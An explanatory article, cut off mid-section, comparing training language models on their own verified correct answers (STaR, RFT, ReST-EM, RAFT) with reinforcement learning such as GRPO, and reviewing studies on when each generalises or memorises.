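# Training language models on their own correct answers, compared with reinforcement learning: when it generalises and when it overfits

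## How models are trained on their own correct answers

Filtered self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own answers, including STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers give the model a set of problems, sample many answers, keep the ones that an automatic checker marks correct, and train the model on those. The methods suit fields where a program can check answers, mainly mathematics and programming. The main alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses the same problems and checker, but it keeps sampling from the model as the model changes, and it usually makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely.

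Researchers disagree about what the model gains. Some hold that training on fixed answers mostly makes a model memorise the training problems, while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new ones. Others find that skills from self-training carry over too, given enough problems. Some treat self-training and reinforcement learning as variants of one algorithm, and some think both only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. They disagree partly because they use one name for different procedures and the word "generalisation" for very different tests.

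### Supervised fine-tuning and the verifier

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token at every step. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to a prompt, and when viewed this way it is called the policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy. The base model is the model before the training under discussion, regardless of any earlier training.

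Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a finished answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the answer and whether or not it is correct, so the result depends on which answers are used for training.

In filtered self-training, a verifier selects which of the model's answers to train on, without checking the reasoning behind them. For a word problem, the verifier is a short program that finds the final number and compares it with the known solution. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses a typical rule. The program takes the last whole number on the line marked as the answer. If it finds none there, it looks for a number in a box, and then for a number anywhere in the text. The number must match the solution exactly. For a programming problem, the verifier runs tests on the code. In *Evaluating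 Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

A problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, shows the whole loop. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many did she sell altogether? The reference solution, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, halves 48 to get 24 for May and adds the two months to get 72. Now suppose a developer samples four rollouts:

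- One follows the reference solution and ends in 72.
- One multiplies 48 by one and a half and ends in 72.
- One takes half of the wrong quantity, arrives at 36 clips for May, and ends in 84. *SCREWS* (2023) contains a wrong answer of exactly this sort.
- One swaps the months, with 24 clips in April and 48 in May, and still ends in 72.

The verifier discards the third rollout and keeps the other three, including the one that swaps the months. SFT then makes the model more likely to produce those three texts. The next time it is given the Natalia problem, it will very likely reach 72. Researchers disagree about how this training affects its performance on other problems.

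*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training after the initial stage, traces the name "rejection sampling" to statistics. A statistician who cannot draw directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and rejects the draws that fail a test. Here the complicated distribution is that of good answers, and the simpler one is that of the model's answers. Lambert also distinguishes the method from best-of-N sampling, in which a developer samples and selects in the same way when answering a user but does not change the model's weights.

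### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

These methods descend from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The expert is a slow search program that simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move, and the apprentice is a neural network that picks a move immediately. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's moves, then guides the expert's search towards promising continuations, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate. With language models, sampling plus a verifier replaces the search, and the model learns to imitate those of its own answers that the verifier accepts.

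*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, extended the idea to written reasoning. It used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In each round, the model answers every training problem once by greedy decoding, meaning that it always takes the most probable next token, and the verifier keeps the correct answers. For each failed problem, the model tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. In the version of this prompt in *ReGenesis* (2024), the clips problem ends with a note giving the hint 72. If the second attempt reaches the right answer, it joins the training set with the hint deleted. The developers then fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept, use the new model to produce the next round of answers, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

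Zelikman and colleagues added the hints because a problem that the model always fails contributes nothing to training, and without hints the model eventually stops solving new problems. To avoid overfitting, they went back to the original model in every round instead of training the latest one further. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the start. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not get started even on addition.

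Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) omits the rounds and the hints and samples many more answers. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a pretrained model on the human solutions in GSM8K. They then used that model to sample 100 answers to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7 (higher temperatures make sampling more random). They removed answers with a wrong result or a faulty calculation, then kept only one answer for each distinct list of equations. For a model with seven billion parameters, an average of 53.3 of the 100 answers were correct, but these contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. They fine-tuned the original pretrained model, rather than the model that had generated the answers, on the remaining answers and the human solutions together.

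ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that answers have a graded score rather than being simply right or wrong. It samples one batch of answers and fine-tunes on it several times, each time keeping only answers above a higher threshold, such as 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.9. Each stage continues from the model that the last stage produced, and human-written answers stay in the training data. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that also alternates between two steps. They removed the rising threshold because, when scores can only be 0 or 1, every threshold in between selects the same answers. They also removed the human-written answers and, like Zelikman and colleagues, restarted from the base model in each round to limit how far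 it drifted towards one task. They sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, but kept at most ten correct answers to each so that easy problems, which yield the most correct answers, would not dominate the training data.

RAFT, or Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning, is the closest of these methods to reinforcement learning in how often it updates the model. It does so after each batch of prompts, while the other methods go through the whole training set first. For each prompt in a batch, RAFT samples several answers from the current model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then fine-tunes the current model on the answers it kept. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, designed the method for human preferences, with a learned model supplying the reward. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, adapted it to right-or-wrong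 rewards, where "highest reward" normally means "correct", and used 1,024 prompts and four answers per prompt in each iteration.

| Method | Answers sampled per problem | What enters the training set | Model that receives the training | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, greedy, plus one with a hint after a failure | Correct answers | The original model, every time | Until accuracy levels off |
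| RFT | 100 | Correct answers with distinct equations, plus human solutions | The pretrained model | One |
| ReST | Many | Answers above a rising threshold, plus human solutions | The latest model | Several |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Correct answers, at most ten per problem | The base model, every time | Several |
| RAFT | A few (four in the 2025 version) | The best or the correct answers | The latest model | Many, on small batches |

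In current usage, RFT means a single round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Iterated RFT repeats this over several rounds, sampling each time from the newly trained model. STaR and ReST-EM are both iterated RFT. The number of rounds matters because it affects how on-policy the training is. In reinforcement learning, training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an earlier or different model. RFT starts out nearly on-policy and becomes less so with every update, because the answers stay fixed while the model changes.

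### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most of the comparisons use. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's language model for mathematics, introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. To measure whether an answer is better or worse than expected, PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that predicts the reward for a given prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected reward.

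Suppose the current model produces eight rollouts for the clips problem and two of them are correct. Each correct rollout scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, so the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the mean from its score and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for a correct rollout and −0.58 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and each wrong one −1.73. A correct rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct rollouts are rare in its group. When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero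 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

After each update, GRPO discards the rollouts and samples new ones from the changed model. To keep training stable, it normally limits how much credit an update can earn for moving a token's probability far from its old value. Many versions also penalise the model for straying from a reference copy, though Chaudhry, for example, set this penalty to zero. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a learned reward model; when the scores come from a verifier, the method is RLVR.

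Chaudhry's experiment compares RFT and GRPO starting from the same base model. In two of the comparisons, both methods also had the same 100 problems and the same limit of 19,200 rollouts. RFT generated all its rollouts before training began, with 192 answers to each problem, and then trained on the correct ones several times. GRPO generated its rollouts across 300 steps, with eight answers to each of eight problems per step, and trained on each answer once, right or wrong. An iterated RFT run sampled from the model three times during training, compared with 300 times for GRPO. The methods therefore differ in at least three ways: how recently the answers were generated, whether incorrect answers are used, and how often training repeats the same text. A gap in accuracy between RFT and GRPO alone does not show which of these differences caused it.

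### Three sources of answers

SFT works on any text, and the answers in these experiments come from people, from another model or from the model being trained. Hired workers wrote the reference solutions in GSM8K, for example. Training on answers from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation, and training on the model's own correct answers is filtered self-training. A human solution can contain steps and phrasing that the model would almost never produce, so SFT has to raise their probability from near zero. The model's own correct answers were already fairly likely under the model, since it generated them itself.

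The name of a training method does not reliably show who wrote the answers. In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), "rejection fine-tuning" means that a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the answers and a filter removes the wrong ones, which is distillation with a verifier. Other methods are borderline cases. Yuan and colleagues kept human solutions in their training set and, in a further experiment, pooled samples from several models. In STaR, the model writes the hinted answers itself, but only after seeing the result. The number of answers also matters. Human data usually offer one solution per problem, while sampling supplies many, so a plain comparison is not entirely fair, as Singh and colleagues concede. When a paper reports that "SFT memorises", it is therefore worth checking whose answers the model learned from and how many there were for each problem.

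### Memorising, overfitting and generalising

If one word in the clips problem is changed so that Natalia sells twice as many clips in May, the answer becomes 144. A model that still gives 72 has memorised the training problem and is repeating the answer it saw instead of working out the new one. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) measures this using puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Its memorisation score is high when a model does well on puzzles it has seen but fails on slightly altered versions of the ones it solved. The score requires both because a model that can't solve any puzzles would also fail on the altered versions, without having memorised anything.

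Overfitting occurs when accuracy on the training problems keeps rising while accuracy on new problems of the same kind stalls or falls. A model can memorise some training answers without overfitting if it keeps improving on new problems. Generalisation is success on problems that were not in the training set, and it comes in degrees. The following tests of generalisation are ordered roughly from weak to strong.

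1. The training problems themselves. High accuracy here shows that training had an effect and is no evidence of generalisation.
2. Held-out problems of the same kind. Singh and colleagues trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, and tested on its separate test questions. Chaudhry, whose problems apply a chain of operations to a range of numbers, went further and made sure that the training and test sets shared no chain of operations either.
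3. Related benchmarks. After training on MATH, Singh and colleagues tested on GSM8K and on a Hungarian school-leaving examination, and after training on one set of programming problems they tested on another.
4. Harder problems. Chaudhry trained on chains of two to five steps and tested on chains of six to eight, over wider ranges of numbers. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematical benchmark built for such tests, has the name "exploratory" for this kind of generalisation: the same strategy, at greater complexity than in training.
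5. Changed rules and new combinations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters and simple rules for transforming them; one rule replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, and another moves the first letter to the end. The tests run from rules identical to those in training, through new combinations of familiar rules, to combinations in which some or all of the parts are new. *OMEGA* has similar tests, and also problems that call for a different strategy from the one in training.
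6. Other subjects, as when a model trained on mathematics faces programming or law.

The fourth, fifth and sixth are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, because the problems differ in kind from those in training. The order is only rough. GSM8K is a different benchmark from MATH but an easier one, so a gain there after training on MATH is some evidence that the model can handle a change of style, but little evidence that it can handle harder problems. Papers also differ in what they count as OOD. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to GSM8K and MATH and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including other collections of mathematics problems, which most people would place at the third level. A reported improvement in OOD accuracy can therefore refer to problems that differ slightly from the training data or to problems that differ greatly.

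Retaining old abilities is separate from gaining new ones. A model may improve on every test in the list but lose an unrelated skill it had before, and a method that preserves old skills is not necessarily better at teaching new ones. Singh and colleagues checked for losses with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks unrelated to the training.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Accuracy also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model gets a problem right in 50 of 200 samples, so its pass@1 is 0.25. The probability that ten attempts all fail is about 0.75¹⁰, or 0.06, so pass@10 is about 0.94. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and calculated the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain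 at least one correct answer. If c of the n samples are correct, that share is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one attempt, and a version of the procedure that allowed 100 attempts solved 70.2%.

Pass@k measures reliability when k is low and whether the model can reach a correct answer at all when k is high. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a test has two problems, and before training the model solves one with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.02. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 0.135 to 0.45, but average pass@100 has fallen from about 0.93 to 0.5, because a hundred attempts used to be enough to solve the second problem most of the time. Training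 that moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce is called sharpening, and its typical sign is a large gain at k = 1 with little or none at high k.

A high pass@k on multiple-choice questions is not evidence of ability, since blind guessing among five options gives a pass@10 of 0.89. The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps more when there are more attempts. Much of the literature reports greedy accuracy, which scores a single answer generated without randomness. This is similar to pass@1 but can give a different number for the same model.

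## The view that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on two tasks under one set of rules and tested it under another. Further reinforcement learning (RL) improved the model's performance under the new rules, while further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it worse. The view that grew out of this work is that SFT teaches a model which answers go with its training prompts, while RL teaches it how to find an answer. Some researchers have extended this view to filtered self-training because it is a kind of SFT.

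### Changing the rules of a card game and a navigation task

The first task, GeneralPoints, is a card game. The model is given four cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, as the prompt states, and every hand contains at least one of them. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different formula, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

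In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. In training it turns by compass direction ("northeast"), and in the test it has to use relative directions ("slightly left"). Both tasks have a text-only version and a version in which the model must recognise the cards or landmarks from images.

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. They first gave it some SFT so that it would answer in the required format. They then ran two separate training runs from that checkpoint with equal computation, one using more SFT and the other using PPO.

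The SFT and RL branches differed in more than the algorithm. Each SFT example paired a prompt with one optimal answer from an expert. In the card game, that answer was a short record of the cards, their values and the formula, without any working. In the RL branch, the model wrote its own answers. After a wrong one, the verifier added a message to the prompt and the model tried again, with up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation. The model could therefore practise correcting its own mistakes, which it could not do with the SFT examples.

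The table gives accuracy on the changed tasks, in per cent, at the shared checkpoint and after each kind of further training.

| Task | What changed | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | Direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
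| Navigation, images | Direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game, images | Black suits to red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, images | New York to other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

SFT lowered every score. In text navigation, per-step accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. This looks like memorisation, because the model kept using the vocabulary it was trained on. Chu and colleagues show one failure in which the prompt allows only turns such as "left" and "slightly right", but the model answers "northwest".

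Some of the other numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. RL added only 3.5 points in the text card game, and the model still failed 85% of hands. The benchmark of new cities has only 18 routes. Its scores correspond to 3 completed routes at the shared checkpoint, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so RL's gain is large but SFT's loss is a single route.

The gains in the card game also depended on the verifier's feedback. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt per hand, RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts and the same computing budget. GRPO normally allows only one attempt, so the experiment may overstate what the algorithm contributes by itself. Every RL run without initial SFT failed because the model produced rambling text instead of an answer the verifier could parse. RL also could not fix a navigation model that SFT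 had badly overfitted.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for RL's advantage when a model can revise its answers. They divide the policy into a part that writes an answer and a part that decides whether to keep it or try again. In RL, one score for the whole attempt affects both parts equally. In SFT, they argue, each token counts separately, so the hundreds of tokens in a solution outweigh the one decision to stop or retry. In their arithmetic experiments, RL generalised better mainly because the model made better decisions about when to retry. However, their proof concerns the penalty for straying from a reference model, and they extend it to SFT only because the two objectives are similar.

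### From mathematics to other subjects

GeneralPoints is an artificial game, and a change in the value of a king is an unusual test. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in ordinary mathematical training. They tested more than 20 published reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To measure transfer, they divided each model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with RL consistently transferred more of their gains, while models trained with SFT often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

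Published models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba. They used the same mathematics problems for SFT and RL. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with long reasoning, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

In mathematics, the two methods produced fairly similar gains. RL raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 53.8%, and SFT raised it to 49.8%. On the other reasoning tasks, RL raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 51.0%, and SFT raised it to 45.3%. On the tasks that need little reasoning, RL raised it from 45.7% to 53.2%, but SFT lowered it to 21.1%.

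SFT on mathematics did transfer to other reasoning, though unevenly. It raised accuracy on a planning benchmark from 10.7% to 68.6%, slightly above RL's 65.4%, but lowered accuracy in programming from 29.7% to 21.9%. The clearest damage was to abilities the model already had, which is forgetting rather than a failure to generalise. Some of the damage may also be due to formatting. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting invented statements, the SFT model scored 2.3%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, probably because it had stopped giving answers in the required form. It had also picked up a habit of deliberating. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email, its output was full of words like "wait" and "alternatively".

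### From outside answers to a model's own

Neither of these experiments trained a model on its own correct answers. The SFT examples came from an expert in one case and from a larger model in the other. Extending the results to filtered self-training takes an argument with three premises:

1. In these experiments, SFT led to memorisation and RL led to generalisation.
2. The cause was the SFT procedure, whoever wrote the answers.
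3. Filtered self-training uses the SFT procedure.

If all three are true, filtered self-training memorises too. The third is true by definition. The second holds only if training on a model's own correct answers has the same effect as training on outside demonstrations, which neither Chu and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues tested.

Chu and colleagues give an argument for the second premise. They repeated SFT on the card game with examples whose prompts contained earlier mistakes and messages from the verifier, much like the prompts in the RL branch. Accuracy under the new rule fell again, and they concluded that the memorisation was due to "the fundamental nature of SFT training" rather than the data. But they changed only this one feature of the data and did not compare an expert's answers with the model's own.

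There is some reason to expect RFT to differ from SFT on expert answers. SFT needs to change the model less when the answers are its own, and those answers usually include working, unlike the expert answers in GeneralPoints. But RFT also trains repeatedly on a fixed set of texts, and Singh and colleagues saw training accuracy increasingly exceed test accuracy over the rounds of ReST-EM.

Xie, Gao and colleagues tested the second premise directly in *Logic-RL* (2025). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 of the puzzles about lying and truthful islanders. For RFT, they sampled answers from the original model and kept the shortest correct one. For RL, they used REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO. To measure memorisation, they changed one islander's statement or reordered the statements in the training puzzles, then used the score from *On Memorization of Large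 Language Models in Logical Reasoning*.

Xie and colleagues conclude that "RFT memorizes while RL generalizes". RFT raised test accuracy slightly while the memorisation score climbed quickly. RL raised test accuracy much further, and the memorisation score barely rose or even fell. The full RL run raised average accuracy from 19% to 89%, and from 1% to 67% on puzzles with eight islanders, one more than in any training puzzle.

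This is the most relevant evidence for the view as applied to self-training, but it covers only one weak version of RFT. Xie and colleagues report the comparison only as a curve. The starting model solved 40% of puzzles with three islanders and 2% of those with seven, so most of its correct answers must have been to easy puzzles. RL could collect answers to harder ones as the model improved. RFT also used the shortest answers, which may have hurt. During RL, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 as it began to check its work and explore alternatives, whereas RFT pushed it towards shorter answers.

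### When SFT on outside answers generalises

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that fine-tuning memorises. Lin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment with two other models. After SFT on bare answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when face cards counted as 5. They then gave it prompts that stated a new rule but marked its answers by the old one, and it scored 68%. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the stated rule because that rule had never varied in training.

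Varying the rule between training examples raised accuracy from zero to 64% when face cards counted as 5, but accuracy reached only 6% with the values 11, 12 and 13 that Chu and colleagues had tested. SFT on examples with worked reasoning did much better, reaching 86% on those values even though every example used the single training rule. Combining worked reasoning with varied rules raised accuracy to 89%, compared with 76% for RL.

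However, Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning with Qwen3-8B after training it with RL on the same game. Their result is good evidence that SFT can pass on a general skill, but weaker evidence that SFT could have produced the skill without RL. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which inflates every method's reported scores.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that, in Llama and Qwen models, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then declined. The reinforcement learning (RL) that followed restored most of the lost accuracy. On this account, the view that SFT memorises and RL generalises is over-simplified, since an early SFT checkpoint can generalise well and RL does not add a fundamentally better ability.

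Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite sequence with longer solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers. The experiment was close to that of Huan and colleagues, and one pass through the data gave similar results, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

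| Benchmark | Base model | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Outside mathematics, accuracy fell sharply, recovered and then passed the base model's. Most of this transfer appeared after the first pass through the training data. Answers also grew longer and then shorter, going from about 800 tokens to 21,400 and then to 12,600 on programming problems. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the model copied the style of long reasoning before it learned to use it.

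Within limits, more repetition did not lead to more memorisation. With the number of updates and the batch size held constant, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 46.8%. Overfitting did appear when Ren and colleagues trained for 16 passes at double the usual learning rate, without reducing it towards the end. Accuracy then dropped on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

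The quality of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with human-written ones to the same problems, which were short and often skipped steps. Training on these lowered the base model's accuracy from 37.5% to 20.4% in programming and from 77.8% to 74.8% on a set of 500 MATH problems. Training on only the larger model's final write-ups, without the exploratory reasoning before them, gave 40.3% in programming and 82.4% on MATH. Training on the full solutions gave 55.1% and 95.1%.

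Ren and colleagues also trained the model on Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its programming improved as well. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a model fine-tuned on GeneralPoints no longer played well when the value of a king changed. Ren and colleagues used a different model and trained it on long solutions that included trial, checking and backtracking as well as the final answer.

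A weaker model gained much less from the same training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the stronger model, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on the MATH problems and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond, although it improved on a broad test of knowledge. In one case it repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its output limit. Even the stronger model became less safe. The share of harmful requests that it fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after SFT on the long solutions, but only to 23.3% after SFT on the short write-ups.

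Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT reached 66.0% on AIME 2024, and the better of two GRPO runs reached 19.7%. This is weak evidence that SFT is the better method. Huan and colleagues got 55.7% from the same base model with GRPO, so the GRPO runs by Ren and colleagues were probably far from the best that RL can do. The SFT model also learned from a larger model's solutions, and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

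These results are strong evidence against the first premise, since SFT on answers from another source can generalise widely given a capable model, good solutions and enough training. They don't test the second premise, because the solutions again came from a larger model. The amount of data may explain some of the remaining gap between SFT and RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT generalised much better once it used as many correct rollouts as RL.

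## The view that self-training generalises when there are enough problems

The experiments behind the claim that SFT memorises mostly used answers from experts or larger models. Researchers who trained a model on its own correct answers usually found that accuracy also rose on problems outside the training set. They saw overfitting too, but treated it as avoidable. They attributed it to too few problems, too many rounds, or training the latest model further in each round instead of restarting from the base model.

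### STaR's gains on new questions

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. CommonsenseQA has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). The table shows the percentage of questions outside the training set that GPT-J answered correctly.

| Treatment of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
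|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

STaR's best result on CommonsenseQA almost matched the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, reached after direct fine-tuning. STaR also learned from fewer questions, using 86.7% of the training set in CommonsenseQA and 28.7% in GSM8K.

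The comparison with direct fine-tuning overstates the benefit of self-training. The directly fine-tuned model answered without any reasoning, so the gap also includes the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning without training gave only 36.6% on CommonsenseQA, so much of the improvement came from training. But Zelikman and colleagues did not compare STaR with training on human-written reasoning. They also ran STaR until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result.

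A model can guess the right answer on CommonsenseQA one time in five, even if its reasoning is bad. Zelikman and colleagues therefore asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher.

For addition, the researchers generated 50,000 sums with numbers of one to five digits. GPT-J at first solved fewer than 1% of the two-digit sums, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR it solved 89.5% of all the sums, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without showing its working. When the researchers later added longer numbers to the training set, training became less stable, but the model solved many sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, which it had never seen in training. This was early evidence that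 self-training can carry over to longer problems.

In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified setting, if a model does better than guessing at every step, each round of such a loop improves it and the process converges on perfect reasoning. In their setting, a solution has a fixed number of steps, and each step has M possible results, one of them correct. The starting model takes the correct step with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ) / M, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its skill. It guesses at random when δ is 0 and is nearly perfect when δ is close to 1.

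Their smallest example has two steps with two possible results each. A solution ends in the right answer if both steps are right or both are wrong, because two errors cancel out. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.6, both steps are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16. Among the solutions that pass the verifier, a step is therefore right with probability 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69. A model that fits those solutions exactly starts the next round at 0.69. Two more rounds raise this to 0.84 and then 0.96, but a model that starts at 0.5 stays at 0.5.

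The example shows how filtering on final answers can gradually remove bad reasoning that the verifier never checks. However, the proof assumes that the training set covers every possible problem and that the model fits the filtered answers exactly. The proof explains why accuracy on the training problems should rise, but it doesn't show that the gains generalise, because there are no held-out problems in this setting.

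### Distinct solutions in RFT

Yuan and colleagues compared RFT with SFT on human solutions. This is a stronger baseline than the one for STaR because both models learn to write out their reasoning. They used LLaMA and LLaMA 2, two generations of open models from Meta. The table gives percentage accuracy on the GSM8K test problems and the average yield from 100 samples per training problem.

| Model | SFT on human solutions | RFT | Correct answers per problem | Distinct lists of equations |
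|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

RFT added five to six points for the four smaller models and nothing for the largest, the 33B model. The 33B model produced the most correct answers but the fewest distinct ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had memorised the human solutions and was mostly repeating them. This overfitting happened during the initial SFT on human solutions, before self-training began, and left RFT with little new material. Sampling at a higher temperature gave the 33B model 4.77 distinct lists per problem, still fewer than the smaller models produced.

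The number of distinct solutions predicted RFT's gains better than the number of samples. Keeping all the duplicates left accuracy about the same, though slightly lower for three of the four models. Three samples per problem were enough for a gain of about two points, and each further doubling added less. By contrast, each doubling of the number of human-solved training problems raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that sampling more solutions does not add new problems.

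Other models' solutions still helped the 33B model. Pooling the samples of all five models produced 13.65 distinct lists per problem and raised the 33B model to 57.9%. Pooling the samples of the four smaller models raised LLaMA 7B to 49.3%. These gains are partly distillation, since many of the solutions came from other models. A 65B model gained nothing from the pooled solutions, possibly because it had already learned more during pretraining.

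### ReST-EM on harder mathematics and programming

Singh and colleagues used harder problems and larger models. They ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using MATH's 7,500 training problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection.

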